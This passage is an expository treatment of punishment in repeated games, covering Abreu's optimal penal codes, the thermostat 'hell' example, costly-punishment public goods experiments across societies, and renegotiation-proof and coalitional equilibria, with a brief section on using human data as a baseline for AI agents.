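4. If player k departs in step 2 or 3, the players go back to step 2 with k as the target.

A punisher who refuses to punish avoids a loss that lasts a limited number of rounds but gives up a bonus that lasts forever. If δ is close enough to 1, the bonus is worth more, however small it is, so punishers carry out the punishment even when it hurts them badly. Abreu and colleagues later replaced the requirement on dimensions with a weaker one.

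### One punishment path per player

Fudenberg and Maskin took the idea of a punishment that doesn't depend on the earlier history from work by Dilip Abreu, who published it two years after them in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988). Abreu proved that strategies don't need a different response to every kind of departure. Any course of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces can also come from strategies with a single intended path plus one punishment path for each player.

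To build such strategies, start with any subgame-perfect equilibrium and find, for each player, the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. With discounting, a worst one exists. Then proceed as follows:

1. Follow the intended path.
2. If player i departs alone, start the worst path for i, whatever i did and however much i gained.
3. If i departs from that path, start it again from the beginning. If another player j departs from it, start the worst path for j.

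Replacing a milder punishment with the worst credible one can only strengthen deterrence. Players follow the punishment paths because those paths are themselves equilibria. Abreu remarks that with discounting there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime."

In the market game, punishment paths aimed at one firm work at a lower δ than high output by both. If firm 1 deviates, it produces medium output in the next round while firm 2 produces high, and in every later round firm 1 produces low and firm 2 medium. Firm 1 gets −4 once and then 3 in every later round. If it refuses the first step, it gets at most 0 in that round and the punishment starts over, so it complies if −4(1 − δ) + 3δ ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Firm 2 is willing to punish because it gets 5 and then 15 in every later round. At δ = 4/7 the punishment is worth 0 to firm 1, which is its minmax value, so no punishment could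 be harsher.

Abreu's result can also show that an outcome is impossible. If the worst credible punishment fails to deter a departure, every other credible punishment fails too. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is the worst equilibrium for both players. Grim trigger's threshold of 0.4 is therefore the lowest δ at which any strategies can sustain permanent mutual cooperation. The worst equilibrium is this easy to find only in simple games, and according to the LSE handout, the punishment paths can be hard to compute in applications.

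### A hundred prisoners and a thermostat

The same constructions can sustain outcomes that nobody wants. In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, imagines 100 prisoners in cages, each with a dial numbered from 30 to 100. Each round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dial settings, and each prisoner's payoff is minus that temperature. The heat does no lasting damage, so nobody can escape by dying.

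This is not a social dilemma, because turning the dial down helps the prisoner who does it and everybody else. In a single round, all of them would choose 30.

Now suppose every prisoner follows a rule of setting the dial to 99, or to 100 if anyone went below the required level in the previous round. The rule has two states, one requiring 99 and the other 100. A prisoner who disobeys does best to go all the way down to 30, since any setting below the required level brings the same penalty.

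| Required setting | Temperature if all comply | Temperature if one sets 30 | Relief now | Extra heat next round | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 | δ ≥ 0.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.30 | 0.70 | 1 | δ ≥ 0.70 |

In both states, next round's temperature is 99 if a prisoner obeys and 100 if they disobey. The rule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.70. The prisoners stay at 99 degrees forever, although they would all prefer 30.

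Setting 30 after every history is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, at any δ and without any threat. The rule is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium with any normal setting between 30 and 99 and a penalty setting one degree higher, as long as δ is at least 0.70. So the prisoners' preferences and patience do not determine which temperature they end up with.

The three-player counterexample does not apply here, even though the prisoners also have identical payoffs. By setting 100, each prisoner helps hold all the others to the minmax value of 99.3 degrees at once, so punishing everybody together works.

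### Objections to the example

Many readers of the post could not see why anyone would turn up the heat because somebody else had turned it down. Under the rule, prisoners do so because refusing to go to 100 causes another round at 100. At δ = 0.9, for example, refusing saves a prisoner 0.70 degrees now but adds a discounted 0.90 later. This reasoning is circular, because it depends on everybody expecting everybody else to follow the rule, but all equilibrium reasoning has this form, including the reasoning behind grim trigger.

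Some readers also claimed that the equilibrium could not be subgame-perfect. That is true of the version in *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up post that presents the example more plainly, where the prisoners respond to a departure by setting 100 forever. During that punishment, a prisoner who goes down to 30 saves 0.70 degrees in every round and risks nothing, because the others are already setting the maximum. This is a Nash equilibrium for patient prisoners but not a subgame-perfect one. When the penalty lasts only one round, a prisoner who departs during it loses the return to 99 degrees that would have followed.

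A sounder objection concerns a prisoner who never obeys. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* considers someone who sets 30 in every round, whatever the others do. The required level then stays at 100 permanently, so the others bring on no extra punishment by lowering their own dials, and all of them gain by doing so. The one-shot deviation check misses this because it assumes that whoever deviates returns to the strategy at once, and that everyone else expects this. After watching the same prisoner disobey fifty times, the others would have good reason to expect more disobedience.

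The post also describes a repair, which is to lower the normal temperature so that the penalty can grow with the number of disobedient prisoners. The rule can then withstand up to around 30 of them. With only 70 obedient prisoners left, raising their dials by one degree heats the room by 0.7 degrees, which is exactly how much one more prisoner cools it by turning his dial from 100 to 30. Beyond that, the penalty would have to rise in bigger steps. A bad equilibrium can thus be more robust if it is less extreme. Two prisoners who deviate together also defeat the original rule, but subgame perfection considers only deviations by one player at a time.

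As another reader noticed, a prisoner who sets 99 but would never punish anybody does just as well as one who would, as long as nobody disobeys. The same is true of every threat that goes unused, so the willingness to punish could disappear without anyone noticing. Occasional mistakes, like those in Selten's 1975 refinement, would give the prisoners a reason to stay willing.

Readers also doubted that anybody would arrive at such a rule. One reader ran a small simulation in the discussion below *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*. Each simulated prisoner either always chose 30, always chose 100, chose a setting at random, or followed the bad equilibrium rule. At each step, a prisoner had a 1 in 8 chance of choosing its strategy again, and was more likely to pick one that paid better. In all ten runs, every prisoner ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. Because the prisoners started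 with random strategies, the simulation suggests that the bad equilibrium is hard to reach, but it doesn't show whether prisoners already in it would get out.

The example was meant as a case against punishment, but it is weaker than it seems because the prisoners punish helpful behaviour, which unsurprisingly turns out badly. Under the folk theorem, the same kind of threat can sustain both good and bad outcomes. Whether a costly punishment option makes cooperation easier to sustain is a separate question.

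### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Ordinary markets also have many equilibria. The LSE handout describes firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost. The cheapest firm serves all the customers, and firms with equal prices share them. Suppose two firms charge a common price and would respond to any undercutting by selling at cost forever. A firm that undercuts slightly gets almost the whole profit once instead of half of it in every round, which is unprofitable if δ ≥ 1/2. That threshold is the same for every price from just above cost up to the monopoly price. If the firms are patient enough, they can even be stuck at a price above the monopoly price, where both would earn more if both charged less. According to the handout, the equilibrium concept gives economists no grounds to assume that the firms will settle on the most profitable price.

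Subgame perfection rules out some Nash equilibrium outcomes when players are impatient. In the market game with three output levels, the non-credible threat of high output forever would sustain low output when δ is at least 1/3, while the credible punishments described above require at least 4/7. This difference disappears as δ approaches 1. For two players, by Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, every feasible payoff combination above the minmax values is then a subgame-perfect outcome. Requiring credible threats still changes what players must be willing to do off the equilibrium path, but it rules out almost none of the outcomes that Nash equilibrium allows.

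Economists had hoped to get sharper predictions from games with a known last round by assuming that each player sees a small chance that the other is irrational. A rational player may then build a reputation by imitating the irrational type, and the models they had studied had far fewer equilibria than infinitely repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the small number of equilibria depended on the kind of irrationality assumed. In a long enough game between two players, a suitable choice of irrational type can bring average payoffs close to any feasible combination above the minmax values, however unlikely that type is. Theorists therefore still have to choose, but among kinds of irrationality instead of among equilibria.

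For patient players, average payoffs are almost useless as evidence for or against subgame-perfect play. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, even average payoffs of 45 for one player and 26 for the other are consistent with it. To predict what players will earn, a theorist must also assume which equilibrium they will reach.

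## Punishment that costs the punisher, in theory and in experiments with people

Most of the threats described so far use the game's ordinary moves, such as ceasing to cooperate, producing too much or turning up a dial. To study costly punishment, such as shunning a strike-breaker, economists use a public goods game with an added punishment stage. The members of a group first decide how much to pay into a shared project, and then they can punish one another.

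The numbers below come from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to contribute. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

| Contributions | A contributor earns | A free-rider earns |
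|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – |

The players then see what everyone contributed, and each can spend up to 10 tokens to punish each other player. Every token spent removes 3 tokens from the target.

### A single round

Self-interested players never punish, whatever the others contributed, because there is no later round in which to earn back the cost. Knowing this, they treat the first stage as a game without punishment and contribute nothing. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, all four keep their tokens and earn 20 each.

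Full contribution can also be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose all four players contribute 20 tokens, and each plans to spend 2 tokens punishing anyone who free-rides alone. A lone free-rider would lose 18 tokens to punishment and end up with 26 instead of 32, so nobody gains by deviating and nobody has to pay for punishment. But if somebody did free-ride, each of the others would do better to keep the 2 tokens, so the threat is not credible, like the monopolist's threat of a price war.

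A contribution game with costly punishment is a better test of subgame perfection than a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. With punishment, a threat that isn't credible could support full contribution in a Nash equilibrium, even in a single round, and subgame perfection rules that equilibrium out. In the prisoner's dilemma, every Nash equilibrium already leads to constant defection, so subgame perfection doesn't change the predicted play.

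### The second-order free-rider problem

Repetition gives players a reason to punish, but each still has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Suppose punishment persuades a free-rider to contribute 20 tokens in the next round. Each of the other three players then receives 8 tokens whether or not they helped pay for the punishment, so each would prefer the other two to pay for it.

Punishment is itself a public good, so people who contribute to the project but don't punish free-ride on those who do both. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The group could punish these people too, but that punishment is also costly, so members can again leave it to others.

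### How patient the players have to be

Without a punishment stage, players can deter free-riding only by withdrawing their own contributions. If any free-riding ends all contributions for good, a free-rider gets 44 once and 20 in every later round. Full contribution is an equilibrium if

32/(1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. No other plan can do better, because a player who contributes nothing always gets at least 20, so no threat can be harsher. Agreeing on smaller equal contributions doesn't help either. If everybody contributes 10, the temptation to free-ride is half as large, but so is the loss when cooperation ends.

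With a punishment stage, the players can use this plan instead:

1. Everybody contributes 20.
2. If exactly one player contributes less, the other three each spend 2 tokens on that player in the same round. Everybody then contributes 20 again from the next round on.
3. If any of the three fails to pay, nobody contributes or punishes ever again.

If two or more players fall short at once, the plan lets it pass. No single player can bring that about by departing alone.

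A free-rider gains 12 tokens and loses 18 in the same round, so free-riding doesn't pay even for somebody who cares nothing about the future. The punishers need some patience. A player who refuses to punish saves 2 tokens now and gives up 12 in every later round, the difference between 32 and 20. Punishing is therefore credible if

12δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/7.

The other states pass the one-shot deviation check at any δ. Once cooperation has ended, a player who contributes or punishes alone only loses tokens. Punishing someone when the plan does not require it also loses tokens and changes nothing.

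The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/7 because the prospect of later rounds has to outweigh a smaller immediate gain. Without the punishment stage, that gain is the 12 extra tokens a player could take, but with it, the gain is only the 2 tokens a punisher would keep by not punishing. If players could spend fractions of a token, the threshold would fall further, to 1/10, because 4 tokens shared equally among the three punishers would be just enough to cancel the free-rider's gain.

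The plan solves the second-order problem by making everybody's future earnings depend on each punisher doing their part. This works only if players can see who paid to punish. In most of the experiments described below, participants could not see this, so they could not have followed the plan even in a game with no known end.

### Does a punishment option only make things worse?

In Jessica Taylor's dialogue about the prisoners and their thermostat, one character suggests that a punishment option makes more bad equilibria possible without adding any good ones. The other agrees and calls punishment useless. They reason that the option lowers players' minmax values, and that patient players could cooperate without it.

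The first half of the claim is correct, as an example with pointless punishment shows. Suppose nobody contributes, but each player has to spend 1 token in every round on punishing the player to their left. If anybody failed to spend the required amount in the previous round, everybody has to spend 2 tokens instead. A player earns 16 tokens in a normal round and 12 in a harsh one. Refusing to punish saves 1 token in a normal round or 2 in a harsh one, but costs 4 in the next round. This is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2. Without a punishment stage, no equilibrium could leave the players with 16 each, because anybody can secure 20 by contributing nothing.

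The second half depends on how patient the players are. When δ is at least 1/2, they can sustain full contribution with or without the punishment stage, so adding it doesn't improve the best outcome the group can reach. When δ is between 1/7 and 1/2, they can sustain full contribution only with the punishment stage. At δ = 0.3, for example, four players can earn only 20 tokens each without it but 32 each with it. Taylor's characters assume infinitely patient players, so they leave out the cases where punishment helps.

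The option to punish makes good outcomes possible but not certain, because contributing nothing and never punishing remains an equilibrium even at δ = 0.3. It takes experiments to learn what real groups do with a punishment stage.

### Turning down unfair offers

The simplest experiment on costly punishment is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so subgame perfection predicts a very small offer and no rejection. If the sum is 100, a responder who rejects an offer of 10 gives up 10 to deprive the proposer of 90.

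Many responders reject offers they consider unfair. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites this as one reason to expect that people would also pay to punish free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues note that some participants in bargaining experiments even reject unusually generous offers. A rejection therefore doesn't always express anger at a low share.

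### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether people punish free-riders when they can expect nothing in return. Earlier experiments by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had allowed costly punishment, but the same people stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build individual reputations. Punishers might therefore have benefited in later rounds.

Fehr and Gächter removed these incentives as far as they could. They recruited 112 students in early 1996, put them in groups of four and told them that the game would last exactly ten rounds. In the "Partner" sessions, the groups stayed the same. In the "Stranger" sessions, the computer drew new groups every round, and the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05%. Every participant played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and the order varied between participants.

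Participants saw how much each group member had contributed, but the computer shuffled the order of the others on the screen so that nobody could track an individual between rounds. They learned their total punishment but not who had imposed it. The price of punishment differed from the standard game. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from the round, and the punisher's cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten.

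Because the last round was known, subgame perfection predicts no contributions and no punishment in all four conditions. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strangers, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Partners, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, the prediction was fairly accurate by the last round, when 75% of strangers and 53% of partners contributed nothing. With punishment, it was far off, especially for partners, 82.5% of whom contributed all 20 tokens in the last round. In one group, all four members contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and all 20 tokens in the last round with it.

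Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and fell as soon as they removed it. Even before participants had seen anyone punished, they evidently expected free-riders to be, and they were right. A partner who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two thirds of the round's earnings. People who contributed more than the average were punished much less.

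These results are evidence against the joint assumption that play is subgame perfect and that everybody cares only about money and knows that everybody else does too. They do not show that each act of punishment lost money. In a group that stays together, even a selfish player may gain by punishing if free-riders then contribute more. In the standard game, a player who spends 2 tokens on punishment breaks even if the target contributes 5 more tokens in a single later round. The Stranger sessions are better evidence of unprofitable punishment, because any improvement in the target's behaviour benefits other people.

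In a 2002 follow-up, Fehr and Gächter again found that cooperation flourished when participants could punish and broke down when they couldn't. They called the behaviour "altruistic punishment", because the punisher pays for it while others benefit, and they identified anger at free-riders as its immediate cause.

### Ten rounds and fifty

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because punishment destroys tokens. A punisher who spends 2 tokens in the standard game removes 6 from the target, so the group loses 8. The group earns 48 tokens more when all four contribute than when nobody does, and six such punishments cancel that gain.

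In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton therefore compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned far more than groups that could not. Their members contributed more and needed less punishment. Gächter explained that free-riders had learned that there were punishers in the group, so the threat was usually enough. Groups bear most of the cost of punishment early but keep benefiting from it for as long as they last.

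This resembles equilibrium cooperation, except in the last round, when any punishment is unprofitable. According to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, average earnings dropped sharply in round 50 as some people tried free-riding and others punished without fear of the consequences.

The participants in this experiment could not easily take revenge on a punisher. Engelmann and Nikiforakis later designed a 30-round experiment to test whether the long-run benefit depends on such restrictions. They compared groups with no punishment, with the standard punishment stage, and with a richer set of punishment strategies. Several evolutionary models had suggested that punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings in the richer setting, even in the long run.

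### Punishing people who contribute

Most early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using a design adapted from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 study. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it.

People in all 16 cities punished group members who contributed less than they did, and the amount of this punishment differed only modestly between cities. In some cities, people also spent heavily to punish members who contributed as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens, where adding a punishment stage did not raise contributions.

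| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The punishment stage raised contributions with at least weak statistical significance in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Participants contributed less in cities where they spent more on antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

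The incentives help to explain this. Punishment deters free-riding only to the extent that free-riders lose more from it than contributors do. If a group takes 9 tokens from a free-rider and 9 from a full contributor, contributing still costs 12 tokens and does not reduce the punishment. Low contributors responded less to punishment in cities with more antisocial punishment.

Revenge seems to be one motive. Participants never learned who had punished them, but they could guess that it was probably someone who had contributed a lot. Across all cities combined, people who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. But revenge can't explain every case. In cities with more antisocial punishment, contributions were already lower in the first round, before any punishment had taken place.

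Herrmann and colleagues also compared their results with national surveys and found that antisocial punishment was stronger in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations are based on student samples from 16 cities and can't establish that either factor causes antisocial punishment, but they make it risky to generalise from one student population to people in general.

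### When the target can hit back

Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them. In 2008, Nikiforakis studied groups in which punished members could punish back, and later economists cite retaliation as one reason a punishment stage often raises a group's earnings only slightly.

Retaliation weakens the incentive to punish by raising the threshold derived earlier. Suppose a punished free-rider spends 1 token on retaliating against each of the three punishers. Each punisher then loses 5 tokens instead of 2, and the lowest δ at which punishing is worthwhile rises from 1/7 to 5/17, or about 0.29. If retaliation costs each punisher 10 tokens, the threshold returns to 1/2, where a punishment stage no longer helps.

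For self-interested players, retaliation also has to be credible. Retaliating lowers a free-rider's own payoff, so a self-interested free-rider would not do it in a single round, though an enraged one might. Willingness to punish without material benefit supports cooperation when cooperators have it, but can undermine it when free-riders do.

### Do punishers earn less?

Another 2008 study, by Dreber and colleagues, reported that people who did not punish earned more in repeated two-player games than people who did. The result became known by the phrase "winners don't punish".

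*When Punishment Pays* disputes that the result from Dreber's game generalizes. In that game, a player punished instead of cooperating or defecting, whereas in most experiments players decide whether to punish in a separate, later step. The game was also played only in pairs, where each player can already retaliate against the other by withdrawing cooperation, as tit-for-tat does. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone, including those who contributed, so a way to punish one person is useful.

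The objection about the order of moves is sound, but the claim about pairs goes too far, because a punishment stage can in theory help an impatient pair too. In the prisoner's dilemma with a reward of 40, suppose the victim of a defection can pay 5 points to take 15 from the defector. Defecting then earns 35, less than the 40 from cooperating. If the players return to cooperation after the victim punishes, but defect forever if the victim doesn't, the victim is willing to pay when δ ≥ 0.25. Without the punishment option, cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.4.

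In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had strong and weak players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the option to punish. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Also punishing them brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

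Comparing the earnings of punishers and non-punishers is also a poor way to measure the effect of punishment. A player whose partners defect a lot will earn less and have more occasions to punish, even if punishing helps. In groups, a non-punisher may earn more because others punish the free-riders, which is the second-order problem. To measure the effect of having the option to punish, experimenters have to assign some people to a game with punishment and others to a game without it, or have the same people play both, as Fehr and Gächter did.

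### Why people punish

Researchers disagree about what makes people pay for punishment that brings them no material return. Three explanations have attracted most attention:

- **A taste for punishing unfairness.** People dislike free-riding or enjoy seeing free-riders suffer, so punishment is worth its price to them.
- **Reputation.** A person known to retaliate gets better treatment later. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* models this for a small version of the ultimatum game. When others can find out about past behaviour at some cost, responders who always reject unfair offers become known as tough bargainers, and fair offers prevail.
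- **Habit.** In everyday life people usually meet again and others are usually watching, so they have learned or evolved to punish. They carry the habit into laboratory games where it has no use.

When groups are anonymous and change every round, participants lose most of the benefit of building a reputation within the experiment. But punishment might still teach the whole pool of participants to behave better, and the punisher could gain from that in later rounds. Fudenberg and Pathak removed this possible gain in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* by hiding all punishment until the end of the session. Participants still punished, and *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that the amount was not significantly different from when punishment was visible. They also continued to contribute, perhaps because they correctly expected others to punish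 free-riders.

Fudenberg and Pathak take this as support for the view that people enjoy punishing. It is strong evidence against a calculated attempt to influence others during the session, but weaker evidence against habit, since a habitual punisher would not necessarily stop when the punishment becomes invisible. People do adjust to some features of the game. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, partners contributed more than strangers, but both groups punished low contributors. Neither design shows whether a lifetime of repeated dealings produced the anger behind the punishment.

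A taste for fairness also fits some of the evidence badly. If it were the main motive, the people who punish should be those who cooperate without being forced to. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* first classified participants by how they behaved when they could not be punished. The free riders punished low contributors, at their own expense, about as much as participants who matched others' contributions did. The free riders also contributed once they could be punished themselves.

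This eases the second-order problem in practice, because the number of people willing to punish doesn't depend on the number willing to cooperate. Elster (2005) credits Fehr's research programme with showing that punishment could overcome that problem. The theory needs an elaborate threat against non-punishers only if punishment is a pure loss to the punisher.

Antisocial punishment requires other motives. Herrmann and colleagues suggest revenge, resentment of people who make others look bad, a wish for everybody to behave alike, and competitiveness. A punisher who spends 1 token to remove 3 gains 2 tokens relative to the target, which may appeal to somebody who cares more about rank than earnings.

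### A human baseline for agents

Researchers can compare artificial agents with people in the same game on several measures. Without punishment, people contribute less and less as the game goes on. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the endowment and 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round.

In games with punishment, the most informative measure is how much a player spends on punishing others who contributed less, the same or more. In Boston, participants spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens if the difference was 11 to 20. If three players each spent 2.74 tokens on punishing a complete free-rider, the free-rider would lose about 25 tokens, twice the gain from free-riding. A purely selfish agent placed among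 Boston students should therefore contribute, even in the last round. Contributing would not show whether the agent cares about fairness, but spending tokens on punishment in the last round would depart from self-interest.

The comparison also has to specify a population, because an agent that often punishes high contributors would look strange beside the participants in Boston but fairly ordinary beside those in Athens. Herrmann and colleagues' data are public, and Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the contributions of the 96 participants in St. Gallen as a benchmark for language models. All of these people knew when the game would end, so their behaviour is a baseline only for agents that also know. It can't be used to test the thresholds of 1/2 and 1/7, which apply to games without a known last round.

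## Other predictions a test can use

Subgame perfection alone gives an experimenter little to test, because it rules out almost no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game (Rasmusen 1992, *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*). An agent that punishes for one round, for ten or not at all may be following some subgame-perfect plan. A test needs a narrower prediction, and several rival theories make one.

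### Renegotiation

Suppose two grim-trigger players have ended up in mutual defection. Each will get 25 a round forever, but each could get 40 if they agreed to forget the defection and start again. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk will do so. If they believe cooperation is available, one past defection gives them no reason to give it up. But a player who expects to be forgiven has no reason not to cheat, so grim trigger no longer deters cheating.

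Farrell and Maskin therefore call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and never gives both players less after one history than after another. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989. Grim trigger fails it, because at δ = 3/4 both players' totals are 160 before a defection and 100 after one. Win-stay-lose-shift punishes for only one round, but it also fails, because both totals drop to 145.

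Renegotiation also undoes punishments in games with a known last round. In the two-round game with moves X, Y and Z, the players chose X first because a deviation would lead both to choose Z, which gives them 1 each. If they can talk between the rounds, they will choose Y instead and get 4 each, whatever happened in the first round. Nothing then holds them to X in the first round, so their ability to agree on the second-best outcome makes them lose the best one. Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), work through a similar game and call the result a paradox.

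### Penance

Cooperation can survive renegotiation if the punisher gains from the punishment. The one-round penance described earlier works this way. A lone defector cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and anyone who departs from the penance alone starts a new one as the offender. Since all the paths rejoin after two rounds, the one-shot deviation check only has to compare two rounds of payoffs:

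| Situation | Following the plan | Departing once | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both should cooperate | 40 + 40δ | 50 + 12δ | δ ≥ 10/28 ≈ 0.36 |
| Offender should cooperate during the penance | 12 + 40δ | 25 + 12δ | δ ≥ 13/28 ≈ 0.46 |
| Punisher should defect during the penance | 50 + 40δ | 40 + 12δ | always |

The middle row sets the plan's threshold. At δ = 3/4, the punisher expects 170 points from the penance but only 160 from agreeing to forget the defection, so the punisher rejects that offer. No other feasible outcome would give both players more than the penance does, so they have no reason to renegotiate.

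*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation, contrary to early versions of Farrell and Maskin's work. Patient players can sustain any feasible outcome above the minmax values with punishments that always benefit the punisher. According to a review of the version published in 1989, these punishments avoid an odd feature of the usual folk-theorem ones, which the victim carries out only because the original offender would otherwise punish the victim.

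In their short reply *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with a stronger result, that cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. The one-round penance achieves this on the payoffs in their example (3, 2, 0 and −1), where it and grim trigger both need δ ≥ 1/3. On the standard payoffs, the penance needs δ ≥ 0.46, while grim trigger needs δ ≥ 0.4. A milder penance also needs only δ ≥ 0.4. At δ = 0.4, the offender cooperates with probability 10/13 instead of with certainty, which leaves both the offender and a would-be defector just willing to comply. The punisher must be able to check afterwards that the offender randomised honestly, as Farrell and Maskin assume players can.

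In the round after a forced defection, the defector should cooperate while its partner defects, and both should cooperate from the following round on. An experimenter has to watch at least two rounds after the defection, because tit-for-tat players behave the same way in the first but swap roles in the second.

### Can the players really start again?

Farrell and Maskin assume that once players agree to forgive, their original plan no longer binds them. DeMarzo and Asheim, whose work they survey, instead treat the original plan as a social norm that any player can invoke at any time. On Asheim's account, agreeing to forgive is risky because the partner may agree to skip a punishment, cheat, and then insist on returning to the norm. Neither player was carrying out the punishment that the norm required, so the episode counts as a departure by both at once and goes unpunished. Players who foresee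 this will refuse to forgive.

Farrell and Maskin would reply that economists usually assume players begin with a good equilibrium because they can agree on one, and that it is odd to let them agree before the first round but never again. This argument is persuasive when players can talk throughout the game, and much less so when they can't talk at all. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the conversation directly. After each round, there is a fixed probability that one player gets to propose a plan for the rest of the game.

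The weak condition also permits many plans. Ray points out that permanent defection satisfies it, since the players' prospects are then the same after every history. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version excludes any plan that at some point gives both players less than another weakly renegotiation-proof plan would. This rules out permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma when players are patient. But when two patient firms compete on price, no plan meets the stronger condition. Even the weak condition limits how those firms can share the monopoly profit, since each must get at least almost a third of it.

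*A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general sufficient conditions by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The penance result above does not depend on that proof, because the table checks the result directly.

### Departures by several players at once

Renegotiation in a two-player game involves every player, but in a larger group some players can depart from the equilibrium together while the rest keep to it. The thermostat equilibrium is vulnerable to this. The prisoners stay at 99 degrees because a lone prisoner who chooses 30 provokes the others into choosing 100. A reader of jessicata's post worked out that two prisoners who both choose 30 hold the temperature at 98.6 even if the other 98 choose 100 forever, so both are better off than before. They don't need to plan this in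 advance, because one can disobey and the other can join in a round later. If the normal setting were 98 degrees, three prisoners would have to choose 30 to be better off.

In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The concept is demanding because it counts such a change even if the group's members would not keep to it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Both would gain by switching to cooperation together, although each would then want to defect again, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium. Versions for repeated games, by Aumann in 1959 and Rubinstein in 1980, let a deviating group commit to a long-term plan even if its members would not want to carry it out.

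Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, remove that long-term commitment. Under their "perfect coalitional equilibrium", a group can act together at any point, but its members judge the departure by what the original plan prescribes afterwards. They illustrate it with three people who decide every month which two of them will share a room:

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
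|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella's payoff** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol's payoff** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

In a single month no pairing is stable. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other. In the repeated game, Ann and Bella can stay together if everyone expects that, if Bella leaves with Carol, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would then get 3 once and 1 in every later month instead of 2 every month, so she refuses to leave when δ ≥ 1/2. Carol would gain from the switch, but it can't happen without Bella's agreement. Similar threats would keep Ann and Carol together once they were sharing.

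Ali and Liu find that a group can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. Grim trigger typically fails their test because it treats all players alike, so in the punishment state they would all gain by abandoning it. The thermostat prisoners have identical payoffs, so no punishment can set their interests against each other. Penalties aimed at particular players work better, unless members can compensate each other in secret. If everyone sees the payments, the plan can include punishment for whoever paid or accepted one.

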